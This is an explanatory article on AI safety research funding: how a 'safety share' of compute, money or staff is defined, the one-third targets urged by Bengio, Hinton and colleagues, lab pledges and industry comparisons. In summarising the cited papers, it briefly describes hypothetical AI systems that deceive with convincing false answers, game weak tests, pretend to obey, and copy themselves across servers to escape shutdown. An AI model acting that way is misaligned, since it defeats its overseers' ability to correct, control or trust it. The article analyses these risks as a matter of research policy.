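# How much of AI research should go to safety: proposed targets, pledges and actual shares

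## What is a safety share a share of?

AI safety research aims to make artificial intelligence systems less likely to cause harm, whether through misuse, error or loss of human control. Capabilities research, which includes training stronger models, aims to make them able to do more. Companies, governments, universities and charities pay for both. Since 2023, prominent researchers have called on companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Also in 2023, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, promised a fifth of its "secured" computing power to a single safety programme.

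These calls and promises all concern a safety share, which is safety research divided by a stated total. The total might be the money a country spends on AI research, the chips a company runs, or the researchers it employs. People often quote the percentage without the total, but the same company in the same week can truthfully report a safety share of 5%, 9% or nearly 17%, depending on which total it uses.

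Both definitions classify work by its purpose rather than its result. A project to find out when a model deceives its users counts as safety research even if it fails or a product team later finds a commercial use for it.

### What a frontier lab pays for

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable AI models. They spend mainly on chips, staff and data. Data spending includes licences for existing text and images and fees for experts who write and grade examples. Labs also use models to generate training data, but that cost counts as spending on chips.

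Few hard figures exist on what labs spend on compute, the computing power that chips supply. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry's chips and finances, has broken down the costs of Anthropic and of two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their finances when they went public in January 2026. The percentages below are shares of total expenses, calculated from Epoch's dollar figures.

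| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and development | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | – | 27% | 15% |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

The Anthropic column is the least certain, since it rests on press reports of a projection the company made near the end of the year. Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a stock market listing has firmer numbers and shows the same general picture. Compute was its largest expense in the second quarter of 2026, at $5.6 billion against $11.6 billion of revenue (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). For the first half of the year, compute cost $8.9 billion. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third, by estimate,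 went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

For the purposes of a safety share, a company's compute has three uses: serving customers, capabilities research and safety research. Serving customers takes compute because every chatbot answer uses chip time. The two kinds of research together make up research compute, the compute a company uses to develop models.

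Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the runs that produce released models took about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024 (roughly $500 million out of $5 billion), 12% of Z.ai's and 23% of MiniMax's. The rest pays for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, and models that the companies never release. Safety teams also run experiments, so they compete for chips mostly with other teams running experiments. In principle, a lab could shift a good deal of compute to safety without taking any from the final training run of its next model, though it would then have fewer experiments to base that run on.

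### One lab, several shares

Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute. It uses 40 to serve customers, 50 for capabilities research and 5 for safety research. The last 5 run software that monitors customers' conversations for signs of misuse, such as an attempt to build a weapon.

| Base | Calculation | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| All compute | 5 ÷ 100 | 5% |
| Research compute | 5 ÷ (50 + 5) | 9.1% |
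| Research compute, with monitoring as both safety and research | (5 + 5) ÷ (50 + 5 + 5) | 16.7% |

Every row describes the same chips doing the same work. Monitoring is hard to classify because it plainly serves safety, but a strict reader would call it a running cost of the product and leave it out of a research budget.

Some writers prefer ratios to shares. If the base contains only safety research and capabilities research, a safety share of one third is a safety-to-capabilities ratio of 1 to 2, a share of one fifth is 1 to 4, and a share of one half means equal funding. The invented lab's share of 9.1% is a ratio of 1 to 10.

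The conversion fails once the base includes anything else. Suppose the lab adopts a target of one third and keeps its compute for customer service and monitoring unchanged. A third of research compute is 18.3 units, which leaves 36.7 for capabilities research, the expected ratio of 1 to 2. A third of all compute is 33.3 units, which leaves only 21.7 for capabilities research, less than safety research gets. Even a fifth of all compute is a more demanding target for this lab than a third of research compute, since it gives safety research 20 units and leaves 35 for capabilities research.

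Sales growth can also change a lab's safety share. If customers double their use and the lab rents 40 more units of compute to serve them, safety falls from 5% to 3.6% of all compute, even though the lab's research hasn't changed. Safety's share of research compute stays at 9.1%, so research compute is the steadier base for a target about research priorities.

The base also needs a date, because labs' compute grows so fast. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute spending in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If a lab set aside a fifth of the compute it holds today, added nothing to that reserve,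 and tripled its total compute every year, the reserve would be 6.7% of its compute after one year and 2.2% after two. OpenAI's 2023 pledge used a dated base, secured compute, which means the compute a company already owns or has contracted for at a given date.

### Money, chips, people and papers

Targets for governments are usually set in terms of money because governments vote on budgets in money. A total in dollars can also cover very different institutions, such as OpenAI and a university group that owns hardly any chips and spends nearly all its money on salaries.

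There is a case for frontier labs setting the target in compute instead. Chips are their largest cost, and every team wants more of them. A safety team with generous salaries but few chips cannot run experiments on the largest models, so a pledge of compute covers the resource it is most likely to lack.

The drawback of measuring by compute is that safety research tends to use fewer chips per researcher. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that labs publish how they allocate compute, and it gave a similar caution about its own figures. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company said that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so a share of compute does not directly measure the whole safety effort.

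The invented lab shows how far the measures can drift apart. Say that a unit of compute costs $10 million, that the lab employs 200 researchers at $1 million each, and that 40 of them work on safety. Leave monitoring aside. Safety then has 9.1% of research compute and 20% of research staff. In money it has $50 million of compute and $40 million of salaries, out of a research budget of $750 million, which comes to 12%. The general rule, for a budget made up only of compute and equally paid staff, is

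share of money = c × share of compute + (1 − c) × share of staff,

where c is the fraction of the research budget that goes to compute (here 550 ÷ 750, or 73%). As labs spend more on chips relative to people, c rises and the money share slides towards the compute share. An organisation that wants to appear generous to safety will do best, on these numbers, to count heads.

Outsiders often use headcounts anyway, because they have little other data. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes statistics that AI companies could collect about their own research. Three bear directly on the safety share: the number of researchers by team, the distribution of compute across activities, and compute's fraction of research spending, which is the c above. The paper rates compute data as highly sensitive, since it reveals information about a company's resources and productivity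 to competitors. Headcounts are easier to get, because personnel departments already keep them and outsiders can partly reconstruct them from sites such as LinkedIn. Chan and colleagues would exclude staff who build products on top of existing models, along with business, marketing and legal staff. Otherwise, hiring salespeople would lower a company's safety share of staff even if its research teams stayed the same.

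Publication counts are a less direct proxy. Anyone can count papers across whole countries and many years, so paper counts are the natural choice for describing the field as a whole. But they don't show how much time and money the research took. One paper may take a student a month, while another may take a team a year and a lot of expensive chips. Companies can also keep results to themselves. If labs publish their safety work more readily than their capabilities work, which would make commercial sense, paper counts will overstate the share of their research that goes to safety.

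Compute can be measured in chips, chip-hours, or the arithmetic operations that chips perform. Because chips differ in performance, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts them into equivalents of one common model, Nvidia's H100, based on the number of 8-bit operations each can theoretically perform. By this measure, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Comparing spending can give a different result from comparing capacity. In 2025 Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing, but according to a leaked OpenAI memo, Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, measured in electrical power, at the end of that year. Epoch suggests several possible reasons, including cheaper chips and growth that came late in the year.

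A safety share measured in operations could be somewhat lower than the same share measured in dollars. Denain and Wu point out that experiments keep chips less busy than final training runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs, so a dollar spent on experiments may buy fewer operations. The gap is probably modest, since most capabilities research consists of experiments too.

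A target for "a lab's compute" has to mean the compute the lab uses, because cloud companies own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have also sold access to these labs' models through their own services, and Epoch estimates that including or excluding the capacity used for this may change a lab's total by 10–25%. Google DeepMind's compute is hard to isolate because its chips come from a parent company that also runs search and advertising. Epoch tries to separate frontier work from the core business but acknowledges that the two overlap.

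### Work on the border

So far, monitoring has been the only doubtful item in the numerator. In a real lab, a good deal of work could count as either safety or something else.

- **Training from human feedback.** People rate a model's answers and the company trains the model towards the answers they prefer, which makes it less likely to do harm and also much easier to sell.
- **Security.** Protecting a trained model from thieves keeps a dangerous tool out of the wrong hands, and it protects a trade secret as well.
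- **Testing before release.** A test of whether a model could help someone attack a power grid is safety work by most people's lights, but a company might equally enter it as a routine cost of launching a product.
- **Research on bias and ethics.** A system that treats some groups unfairly does harm, so this work fits a broad definition of safety, while people whose main concern is loss of human control often leave it out.

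Published categories do not settle these cases. Chan and colleagues divide AI research into capabilities research and "safety and security research", which groups security with safety. But their proposed breakdown of compute is by stage of work (training, evaluation, experimentation, internal use of models, and deployment to customers) and has no category for safety. Experiments by a safety team and a capabilities team would be counted together, and somebody would still have to sort them by purpose. Chan and colleagues name categorising compute as the main obstacle to collecting the figures, and they warn that results from different companies may not be comparable.

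Suppose that 5 of the invented lab's 50 units of capabilities research are training from human feedback, and that the lab decides to call this safety research. Its safety share of research compute doubles, from 9.1% to 18.2%, because those 5 units move from capabilities to safety. If it also counts monitoring, the share rises to 15 units out of 60, or 25%. Depending on its definitions, the lab can report 5% or 25% for the same use of compute.

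A safety target has no definite meaning until it specifies what the share is a share of and lists which work counts as safety. An auditor would need that list before starting. For example, a usable target could require that at least a third of research compute, measured in chip-hours over a calendar year, go to safety work, including tests for dangerous abilities but excluding training from human feedback and the monitoring of customers.

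## Who has called for a fixed share, and what exactly did they ask for?

The best-known call came on 24 October 2023, a week before Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues asked "major tech companies and public funders" to set aside at least a third of their AI R&D budgets for "ensuring safety and ethical use", which they described as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities".

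The paper has 24 authors. Bengio, Hinton and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing had each won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Insurance Journal (2023) also highlighted the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a Nobel laureate, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. All 24 listed a university or research institute as their affiliation, and none listed a frontier lab, the kind of company that would have to pay.

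### The terms of the October paper

The share is a share of the budget for AI research and development. "Major tech companies" is a broader group than the frontier labs because it includes firms that mostly build AI into other products. Bengio and colleagues did not define an AI R&D budget. This matters little for a company that works only on AI, but it leaves much room for interpretation at one like Google.

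They were more specific about what the money should buy. Just before the call for a third, they listed five kinds of research problem:

- **Oversight and honesty:** more capable systems get better at exploiting weak tests, for example with answers that are false but convincing.
- **Robustness:** systems behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training.
- **Interpretability:** researchers can test large models only by trial and error, because they do not understand the inner workings.
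- **Risk evaluations:** developers discover some abilities only during training or well after release, and need to detect the hazardous ones sooner.
- **Emerging challenges:** future systems might fail in ways that exist so far only in theory, such as pretending to obey.

Bengio and colleagues remarked that simply making systems more capable is unlikely to solve some of these problems. That remark could serve as a test for borderline work, though they did not offer it as one. If a company would do the work anyway to build a better product, there is less reason to count it toward the safety third. The term "ethical use", by contrast, widens the category to include research on bias and discrimination.

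The word "comparable" is harder to interpret. When safety gets a third of the budget, the two amounts are equal only if another third goes to something else. A public funder that also pays for AI in medicine or climate science might divide its budget this way. A frontier lab probably would not, so for a lab "comparable" has to mean "of the same order".

The one-third target is also voluntary. It appears in the paper's passage on technical research, while the measures that Bengio and colleagues wanted regulators to enforce appear in a separate passage on governance. Those measures include model registration, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and legal liability for foreseeable harm. Bengio and colleagues set no deadline for reaching a third and no penalty for missing it.

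Several news outlets changed the terms of the request. BetaKit's *Hinton, Bengio, among 24 expert signatories with policy-focused AI recommendations* described it as a request to industry labs and left out public funders. VentureBeat and Insurance Journal referred to governments instead of "public funders". Hemmadi's (2023) *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety* reported a demand for a third of "their budgets", omitting "AI R&D".

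Dropping those words changes the amount considerably. By the Epoch AI figures given earlier, a third of Anthropic's total expenses in 2025 is about $3.2 billion. A third of its R&D budget would have been between $1.4 billion and $2.3 billion, depending on how much of its spending on staff and other costs counts as research.

### The Oxford statement

A second group published almost the same number a week later. Earlier that October, Bengio, Yao, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, had convened scientists from China and the West at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. The meeting became the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, ran it with Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and the Ditchley Foundation.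 According to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), its purpose was to build a shared understanding of the risks and inform talks between governments.

CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (31 October 2023) carries the full statement in English and Chinese. The signatories wanted "leading AI developers" to make a "minimum spending commitment" of at least a third of their AI R&D spending to AI safety. They also asked government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance "in at least the same proportion".

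The number and the base match the October paper, but the other terms differ. "Leading AI developers" is a narrower group than "major tech companies" and comes close to the frontier labs. The signatories wanted a "commitment", which implies a promise that others can hold a company to. The phrase "ethical use" no longer appears. The companies' share covers only AI safety, while the governments' share also includes governance research. The clause on governments is ambiguous about its base. It most naturally means a third of what an agency spends on AI research, but it could also mean only that public funding should keep pace with the companies' effort.

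The Chinese text is slightly stricter than the English. It calls for developers to commit at least a third of their AI research and development funds to AI safety *research*, where the English has only "AI safety". Under the English version, a company could try to count the monitoring of its customers towards the third, which would be harder to defend under the Chinese version.

Nineteen people signed the Oxford statement. Six of them had also signed the October paper: Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang, Dawn Song of Berkeley and Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto. Those six include all four conveners, so the two documents are better read as one campaign than as two independent endorsements of the same figure. Hinton did not sign the Oxford statement. New signatories included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, and Sana Khareghani, a former head of the British government's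 Office for AI.

The Oxford statement is also the clearest evidence of support for a fixed share among Chinese researchers. Besides Yao and Zhang, its signatories included Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and HongJiang Zhang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI. Two more Chinese academics, Lan Xue of Tsinghua and Qiqi Gao of the East China University of Political Science and Law, had put their names to the October paper. All are senior figures at prominent institutions, but they signed as individuals alongside Western colleagues, so their support does not amount to a Chinese proposal for a Chinese target. A news report quoted in *The actual statement*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gave the figure as 30% of developers' research budgets, but the signatories had written one third in both languages.

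### The version in *Science*

A revised version of the October paper appeared in the journal *Science* on 20 May 2024, just before a second AI summit, in Seoul. Its new title was *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. Tsinghua University published a Chinese translation and highlighted three authors, Yao, Zhang and Xue, who hold posts at its institute for the international governance of AI.

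Most of the visible change is in emphasis. The first version's abstract introduced a "short consensus paper" on the risks of advanced systems. The new abstract opens with companies shifting to general-purpose systems that can act and pursue goals autonomously, and it describes the dangers as extreme risks. The call for at least a third remained, with the same base and addressees. The reworded sentence directs the money to the research problems listed before it as well as to safety and ethical use, which ties the share more closely to specific work. Around publication, some of the authors argued for safety funding without giving the number. In the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, Song asked for "dedicated resources and priority" for safety.

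The dialogues continued in Beijing and then at a third meeting in 2024, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, which wrongly places the first one at Bletchley Park. In September 2024 Yao, Bengio and others proposed a set of global AI safety and verification funds. Governments, philanthropists and corporations would pay into the funds, which would then sponsor independent research on technical checks (Fortune, 2024). This differs from a quota for each company, because a lab that met a one-third target could spend all the money on its own staff and chips, whereas a lab that paid into a pooled fund would not choose the projects.

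### Hinton, Bengio and the one-to-one ratio

In his report on the October paper, Hemmadi added that Bengio and Hinton had earlier argued for spending as much as a dollar on safety for every dollar spent on capabilities. Hinton called for roughly this on Twitter on 5 May 2023, after leaving Google that spring to speak more freely about AI's dangers. He wrote that development should continue, but that people should "put comparable resources into making sure it's safe" (Fortune, 2023).

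Hinton returned to the idea later that year at the Collision technology conference in Toronto. According to the University of Toronto's *Risks of artificial intelligence must be considered as the technology evolves*, he suggested that government might encourage the big companies to put "comparable resources" into understanding how AI could go wrong and try to take control. He said that 99 very smart people were then trying to make AI better for every one trying to work out how to stop it taking over, and that "maybe you want to be more balanced". The 99 to 1 ratio was a figure of speech about people, not a measure of budgets. Hinton soon put his name to a paper that called one third "comparable", so he may not have meant strict equality when he used the word in May.

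The part of the claim about Bengio rests only on Hemmadi's sentence. He named no ratio in his submissions to the US Senate that year. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told a Senate subcommittee in July that AI's risks called for investment on the scale of the space programme or nuclear technology. This concerns the absolute size of the effort, so a company or country could meet it at almost any ratio if it spent enough in total.

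In December 2023, after both October documents, Bengio made a different proposal his main recommendation to a Senate forum. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he argued that developers of potentially catastrophic systems should have to demonstrate safety before full training and deployment, much as drug companies do for new medicines. He expected this rule to give companies a strong incentive to invest in safety research. The share a company spent on safety would then depend on how much it cost to demonstrate safety, and might be much less than a third. If nobody knew how to demonstrate it, the company could not release the model, however much it spent. The statement also proposed several government-funded non-profit labs, spread across democracies, to work on safety and on defences against dangerous AI.

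Hinton later switched to giving his figures as shares of computing power. In June 2024 he said that companies should use 20 to 30% of their computing resources to study how a smarter intelligence might escape human control, according to BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024). The same article later rounds this to "roughly a third". In an April 2025 interview, he put the figure at "like a third" of computing power, according to CBS News's *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*. Nolan (2025), in *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, covered the same interview on 28 April.

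Hinton made these remarks in interviews, and it would be a mistake to read the changes from "comparable" to a third, to 20 to 30%, and back to a third as considered revisions. The change in what the share is measured against matters more than the change in the number. He spoke of companies' computing power in general, which, taken literally, includes the chips that serve customers. On that reading, the top of his 2024 range, 30%, would give safety research 30 units of compute at the invented lab from the previous section and leave capabilities research 25. He may well have meant only research compute, in which case safety research would get 16.5 units and capabilities research 38.5.

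Hinton's June 2024 figure also has a narrower purpose than the one in the October paper. He tied it to how AI might evade control, so research on bias, and perhaps on criminal misuse, would not clearly count toward it.

| Date | Who | Share | Of what | Addressed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Hinton | "Comparable resources" | Not stated | Nobody in particular |
| 2023, Collision conference | Hinton | "Comparable resources" | Not stated | Big AI companies, with government encouragement |
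| 24 October 2023 | Bengio, Hinton, Yao and 21 others | At least one third | AI R&D budget | Major tech companies and public funders |
| 31 October 2023 | 19 signatories of the Oxford statement | At least one third | AI R&D spending | Leading AI developers, with government agencies to fund outside research in the same proportion |
| May 2024 | Bengio, Hinton, Yao and others, in *Science* | At least one third | AI R&D budget | Major tech companies and public funders |
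| June 2024 | Hinton | 20–30% | Computing resources | AI companies |
| April 2025 | Hinton | About one third | Computing power | AI companies |

### Responses from companies and governments

It appears that no frontier lab has adopted any of these figures and that no government has written one into law or applied one to its own research budget. OpenAI's July 2023 promise of a fifth of its secured compute comes closest to a company target, but it predates the October paper and uses a different base.

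When CBS News asked the AI labs named in its April 2025 report how much of their compute went to safety research, none gave a number. The labs said that safety was important and that they supported regulation in general, though CBS News noted that they had mostly opposed the rules lawmakers had proposed. Without public figures, outsiders cannot tell how far a particular company is from the one-third target. Hinton told both BNN Bloomberg and CBS News that the labs were devoting much less than he recommended, but neither report gives a figure to support this.

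He did not expect companies to close the gap on their own. In the BNN Bloomberg interview he argued that profit and competition work against it, since if one company pulled out of the race, the others would keep going. He was more hopeful about a rule that bound everyone, and doubted that companies "would object if all of them had to do it". He said such a rule might be workable because it would burden each company equally. A binding rule goes further than the October paper he had signed, which only asked companies to reach a third. It would also make it more urgent to define the base, since a legal requirement for "a third of compute" would be much harder on a lab with many customers than on one with few. The proposals of autumn 2026 again used compute as the base.

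## Why one third?

Neither the October 2023 paper nor its 2024 revision in *Science* contains a calculation that yields one third. Both argue that safety research needs far more money than it gets, and then name a figure. Their arguments support a large increase in funding much better than they support one third specifically.

### The argument in the two papers

Bengio and colleagues begin with the possible harms. Companies are racing to build general systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work, and are giving those systems more autonomy. Nobody yet knows how to make such a system reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. A system with other aims might win people's trust, acquire money, break into computers and copy itself across servers to escape shutdown. The most extreme outcome they foresee is "the marginalization or even extinction of humanity".

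The paper then argues that there may be little time. In 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2 could not reliably count to ten, and four years later AI systems were writing software. The paper says that AI might outperform people in many critical areas within this decade or the next, and that companies could soon pay for training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger than the latest ones. The notes to the 2024 version support the claim about spending with the accounts of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which held $113.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2022. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had put the cost of developing GPT-4 at more than $100 million, so Alphabet's reserves would have covered roughly a thousand projects of that size.

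The 2023 text states that safety research lags behind but gives no number. The 2024 version adds an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety.

The paper also argues that work on the open problems needs to start early. It says that greater capability alone will probably not solve some of them. This point is important to the argument because if capability alone were enough, ordinary product development would solve them. The paper draws a comparison with climate change, which the world took decades to acknowledge and confront, and warns that decades could be too long for AI. When the first version came out, Bengio said that investment in safety "needs to happen fast" because AI was advancing much faster than the precautions, Insurance Journal reported.

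In their passage on regulation, Bengio and colleagues liken AI developers to manufacturers that release waste into rivers to cut costs. The comparison also bears on spending. The company keeps the savings while other people live with the damage, which economists call an externality, so the company spends less on prevention than society would want. Hinton later named another such pressure, blaming soaring share prices for the industry's weakening attention to safety, according to BNN Bloomberg.

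The 2023 text connects its call for a third to the reasons before it only with the phrase "Given the stakes". In the nearest citation, Bengio and colleagues cite *Unsolved problems in ML safety*, a 2021 paper by Dan Hendrycks and three co-authors, for the research problems rather than the size of the budget.

### From "much more" to a third

Anyone who accepts these steps has good reason to want safety research to grow a great deal from a low base, but the steps give no reason to choose a third over a fifth or a half. To choose between those, a funder would need to know how much each extra dollar of safety research reduces the risk and what society loses by not spending that dollar on capabilities. Some economists have since built models that derive a share from assumptions about these quantities, but neither paper contains anything similar.

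An invented example of two labs, whose leaders all accept every step of the argument, shows how much the argument leaves out. At the first lab, each 5% of the research budget spent on safety halves the remaining risk of disaster, so spending a fifth of the budget cuts the risk to one sixteenth of its original level, and spending a third cuts it to about one hundredth. At the second lab, halving the risk takes 30% of the budget, so spending a fifth leaves 63% of the original risk and spending a third leaves 46%. The first lab could make a reasonable case for stopping at a fifth, while the second would have strong grounds for going well beyond a third, or for not building the system at all.

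The steps also do not quite establish that the target should be a share. If the reason to fund safety research is that problems remain unsolved, the most natural target is the amount of money needed to solve them. The argument from speed better supports a ratio, because if safety research has to keep up with capabilities research, it makes sense to tie their funding together.

The authors also gave companies and public funders the same number, which is further evidence against an unpublished calculation. Their argument about waste in rivers applies to companies, which profit from taking risks with other people's safety, but it doesn't apply in the same way to a government agency that pays for AI research in medicine. A calculation would probably have produced a different share for each.

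The paper describes the amount only as "comparable", which fits loosely, since one third is half of the remaining two thirds. The words "at least" make the description fit a little better, because a lab that split its budget evenly would also comply. Perhaps one third was the smallest share the authors were willing to call comparable.

None of them appears to have explained the choice in public. When Bengio, Hinton and colleagues announced the *Science* version on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety, their post gave the abstract and the list of authors but no reason for the figure. Hinton gave no reason in later interviews either, where his number moved between 20% and a third. The one-to-one ratio that Hemmadi attributed to Bengio and Hinton suggests that a third was a compromise. It was well above what anyone thought companies were spending, but it stopped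 short of making safety equal to their main business, and 24 people with different views could sign it. This is a guess about motives, but it fits the texts better than an unpublished calculation does.

One third may be a sensible rule of thumb, but its defenders should present it as a judgement about the right order of magnitude. They should not treat a lab at 30% as a failure or a lab at 35% as safe.

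### Safety costs in other industries

Bengio and colleagues borrowed a method from other dangerous technologies, not a budget. In the 2024 version, they call on developers to make safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They cite guidance on safety cases from Europe's air traffic organisation, the US Food and Drug Administration (for pumps that feed medicine into a patient's veins) and Britain's Ministry of Defence. Spending would then depend on what it costs to make the case, as it would under the rule Bengio proposed to the Senate forum.

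In the LessWrong post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) argued for devoting a quarter of compute to safety, partly because safety often accounts for 20–30% of a nuclear plant's capital cost. The post dates from November 2026, so it can't explain where one third came from, but the comparison would lend some support to a target of about that size if it were valid.

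The evidence for this claim is thin. ptd cites a record in the US Department of Energy's archive of technical reports and Hitachi's answer to a European survey of small-reactor designers. The post doesn't quote either document or list which items count as safety. One vendor's answer is also a weak basis for a claim about the whole industry. And ptd describes 20–30% as a lower bound, so the midpoint of 25% is the middle of a range of minimums rather than a typical figure for nuclear plants. Until someone sets out the underlying accounts, the claim is best treated as unconfirmed.

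Other nuclear figures suggest a much smaller share. American Action Forum's *Putting Nuclear Regulatory Costs in Context* (2017) drew on the annual reports of US power companies and found continuing regulatory costs of $7.4 million to $15.5 million per plant per year, mostly for paperwork. Over the 40 years of an initial US operating licence, that comes to between $296 million and $620 million, undiscounted. For an illustrative plant that cost $10 billion to build, this would equal 3–6% of the construction cost. The range excludes regulatory capital spending, fees to the federal government, and long-term liabilities of $219 million per plant, largely for waste disposal. Paperwork is also not the same as making a reactor safe, so these figures do not refute ptd's. They do show that the safety share for a single industry can be a few per cent or a quarter, depending on which costs are counted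 and what total they are divided by.

American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, by contrast considers nuclear power among the safest forms of energy and argues that the cost of regulation deters companies from building new reactors. Those who want AI labs to spend like nuclear operators therefore have to show that the operators spend the right amount, not just a lot.

A reactor's safety costs are hard to separate from its other costs. Early reactors became more expensive as their owners added safety and operational improvements after construction, according to What is Nuclear's *Economics of nuclear power*, and a single improvement can serve both purposes. Regulators' quality requirements often lead owners to buy more expensive components even for parts of a plant that have no safety function, and an accountant could count the extra cost as either safety or ordinary construction.

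The same difficulty is greater in drug development, because the large trials, which cost the most, test both whether a drug works and whether it does harm. Trials in people usually take up more than half of what a company spends directly on developing a drug, so counting them all as safety makes the industry appear to devote most of its research to safety. Suppose a company spends $100 million on discovering a drug, $20 million on toxicity tests in animals, $30 million on small trials to find a safe dose and $150 million on large trials in patients. Safety's share is 17% if only the animal tests and small trials count, and 67% if the large trials count too. Aircraft pose a similar problem, because a second hydraulic system is both a safety measure and part of the aircraft.

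Even clean figures from these industries would not measure a research share, because a nuclear builder applies known methods to a known design and a drug company runs trials to an established pattern. Bengio and colleagues say that such methods do not yet exist for advanced AI systems: "we would not know how to make them safe", nor how to test their safety properly. The money they ask for would pay to invent those methods. A method that works might serve every later model at little extra cost, whereas each new reactor needs its own containment building. But years of research might produce nothing usable, so the right share for AI could be lower or higher than in a mature industry.

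The early decades of nuclear power would be a better comparison. Engineers spent about 20 years trying dozens of coolants, fuels and configurations before they had an economical plant. Knowing what share of that research went to safety, and whether it was enough, would be more useful to AI funders than the cost breakdown of a modern reactor.

### Objections to a spending target

One objection to any fixed share, whether a third or a tenth, is that the amount spent on safety grows with the industry even if the problem does not. Suppose a lab has a research budget of $3 billion that grows fourfold a year, about the recent pace of Anthropic's compute spending. A third of the budget is $1 billion now and $16 billion two years later. The lab is unlikely to have 16 times as many worthwhile safety projects by then.

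But each project would also cost more. Bengio and colleagues stress that new abilities appear unexpectedly as models grow, so researchers can't rely on cheap tests of small, old models to find the faults of large, new ones. The alternative, a fixed sum, would shrink as a share of the budget, just as a fixed reserve of chips would shrink as a share of all chips. After two years, $1 billion would be about 2% of this lab's budget. Under a fixed share, expansion also costs more. At a ratio of 1 to 2, the lab must spend another $1 on safety for every additional $2 it spends on capabilities research, which works like a 50% surcharge.

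Because of that surcharge, a lab can reach one third without doing any more safety research. The invented lab of the first section, which uses 5 units of compute for safety research and 50 for capabilities research, could do so by cutting capabilities research to 10 units. People who want to slow the development of the most capable models would welcome the cut, but those who mainly want more safety research would gain nothing. An organisation that wants both results should set a minimum amount for safety research as well as a share.

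A related worry is that nobody knows how productive safety research will be, so any number fixed today may prove badly wrong. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled a lab that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. A regulator tries to minimise the risk of catastrophe while limiting the services customers lose and the delay to new capabilities. When Gan compared rules that hold the shares constant, committing to one before the safety technology was known did little harm, unless safety work also advanced capabilities.

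That exception covers much real work, such as training from human feedback. If a lab met its target mainly with such projects, the commitment could speed up development of the systems it was supposed to make safer. Gan's result is a reasonable answer to people who would wait for better information before committing to any share. But it concerns the downside of committing early and doesn't favor one third over other shares.

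The supply of able researchers is a more practical constraint. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety took about 6% of Anthropic's AI research and development compute in one week of July. Reaching a third would take five and a half times as much. A lab can reassign chips within days, but it can't find five times as many people with good ideas for using them. If funding grew faster than the supply of researchers, much of it might go to weak projects or to higher pay for people already in the field.

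Several things weaken this objection. The 2023 call set no deadline, so a funder could raise the share in steps and give universities time to train people. Many capabilities researchers already have the skills that safety research needs, and each one who switches adds to the safety workforce while reducing the capabilities workforce. Labs also depend less on human labour than they did in 2023. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research made up about 12% of Anthropic's research and development compute in the same week, and safety teams can use such systems too.

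The last reply has limits, because two of the problems on the authors' list are models that produce false but convincing answers and models that might pretend to obey. People still have to check a model's work on these problems with particular care, so the shortage of experienced researchers would shift towards checking. The objection is therefore a good reason to phase in a target, but not to leave the share where it is.

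The most serious difficulty is that spending is an input and doesn't measure what the research achieves. Two labs could each devote a third of their research to safety, and one might learn how to detect a deceptive model while the other learned nothing. A company under pressure to spend will also tend to choose projects that help its products anyway, or to relabel existing work. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield (2026) faced the risk of relabeling in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, where they tried to define capabilities research for a limit on compute. They require a definition that still works when companies "adjust or reframe their activities" to avoid the label.

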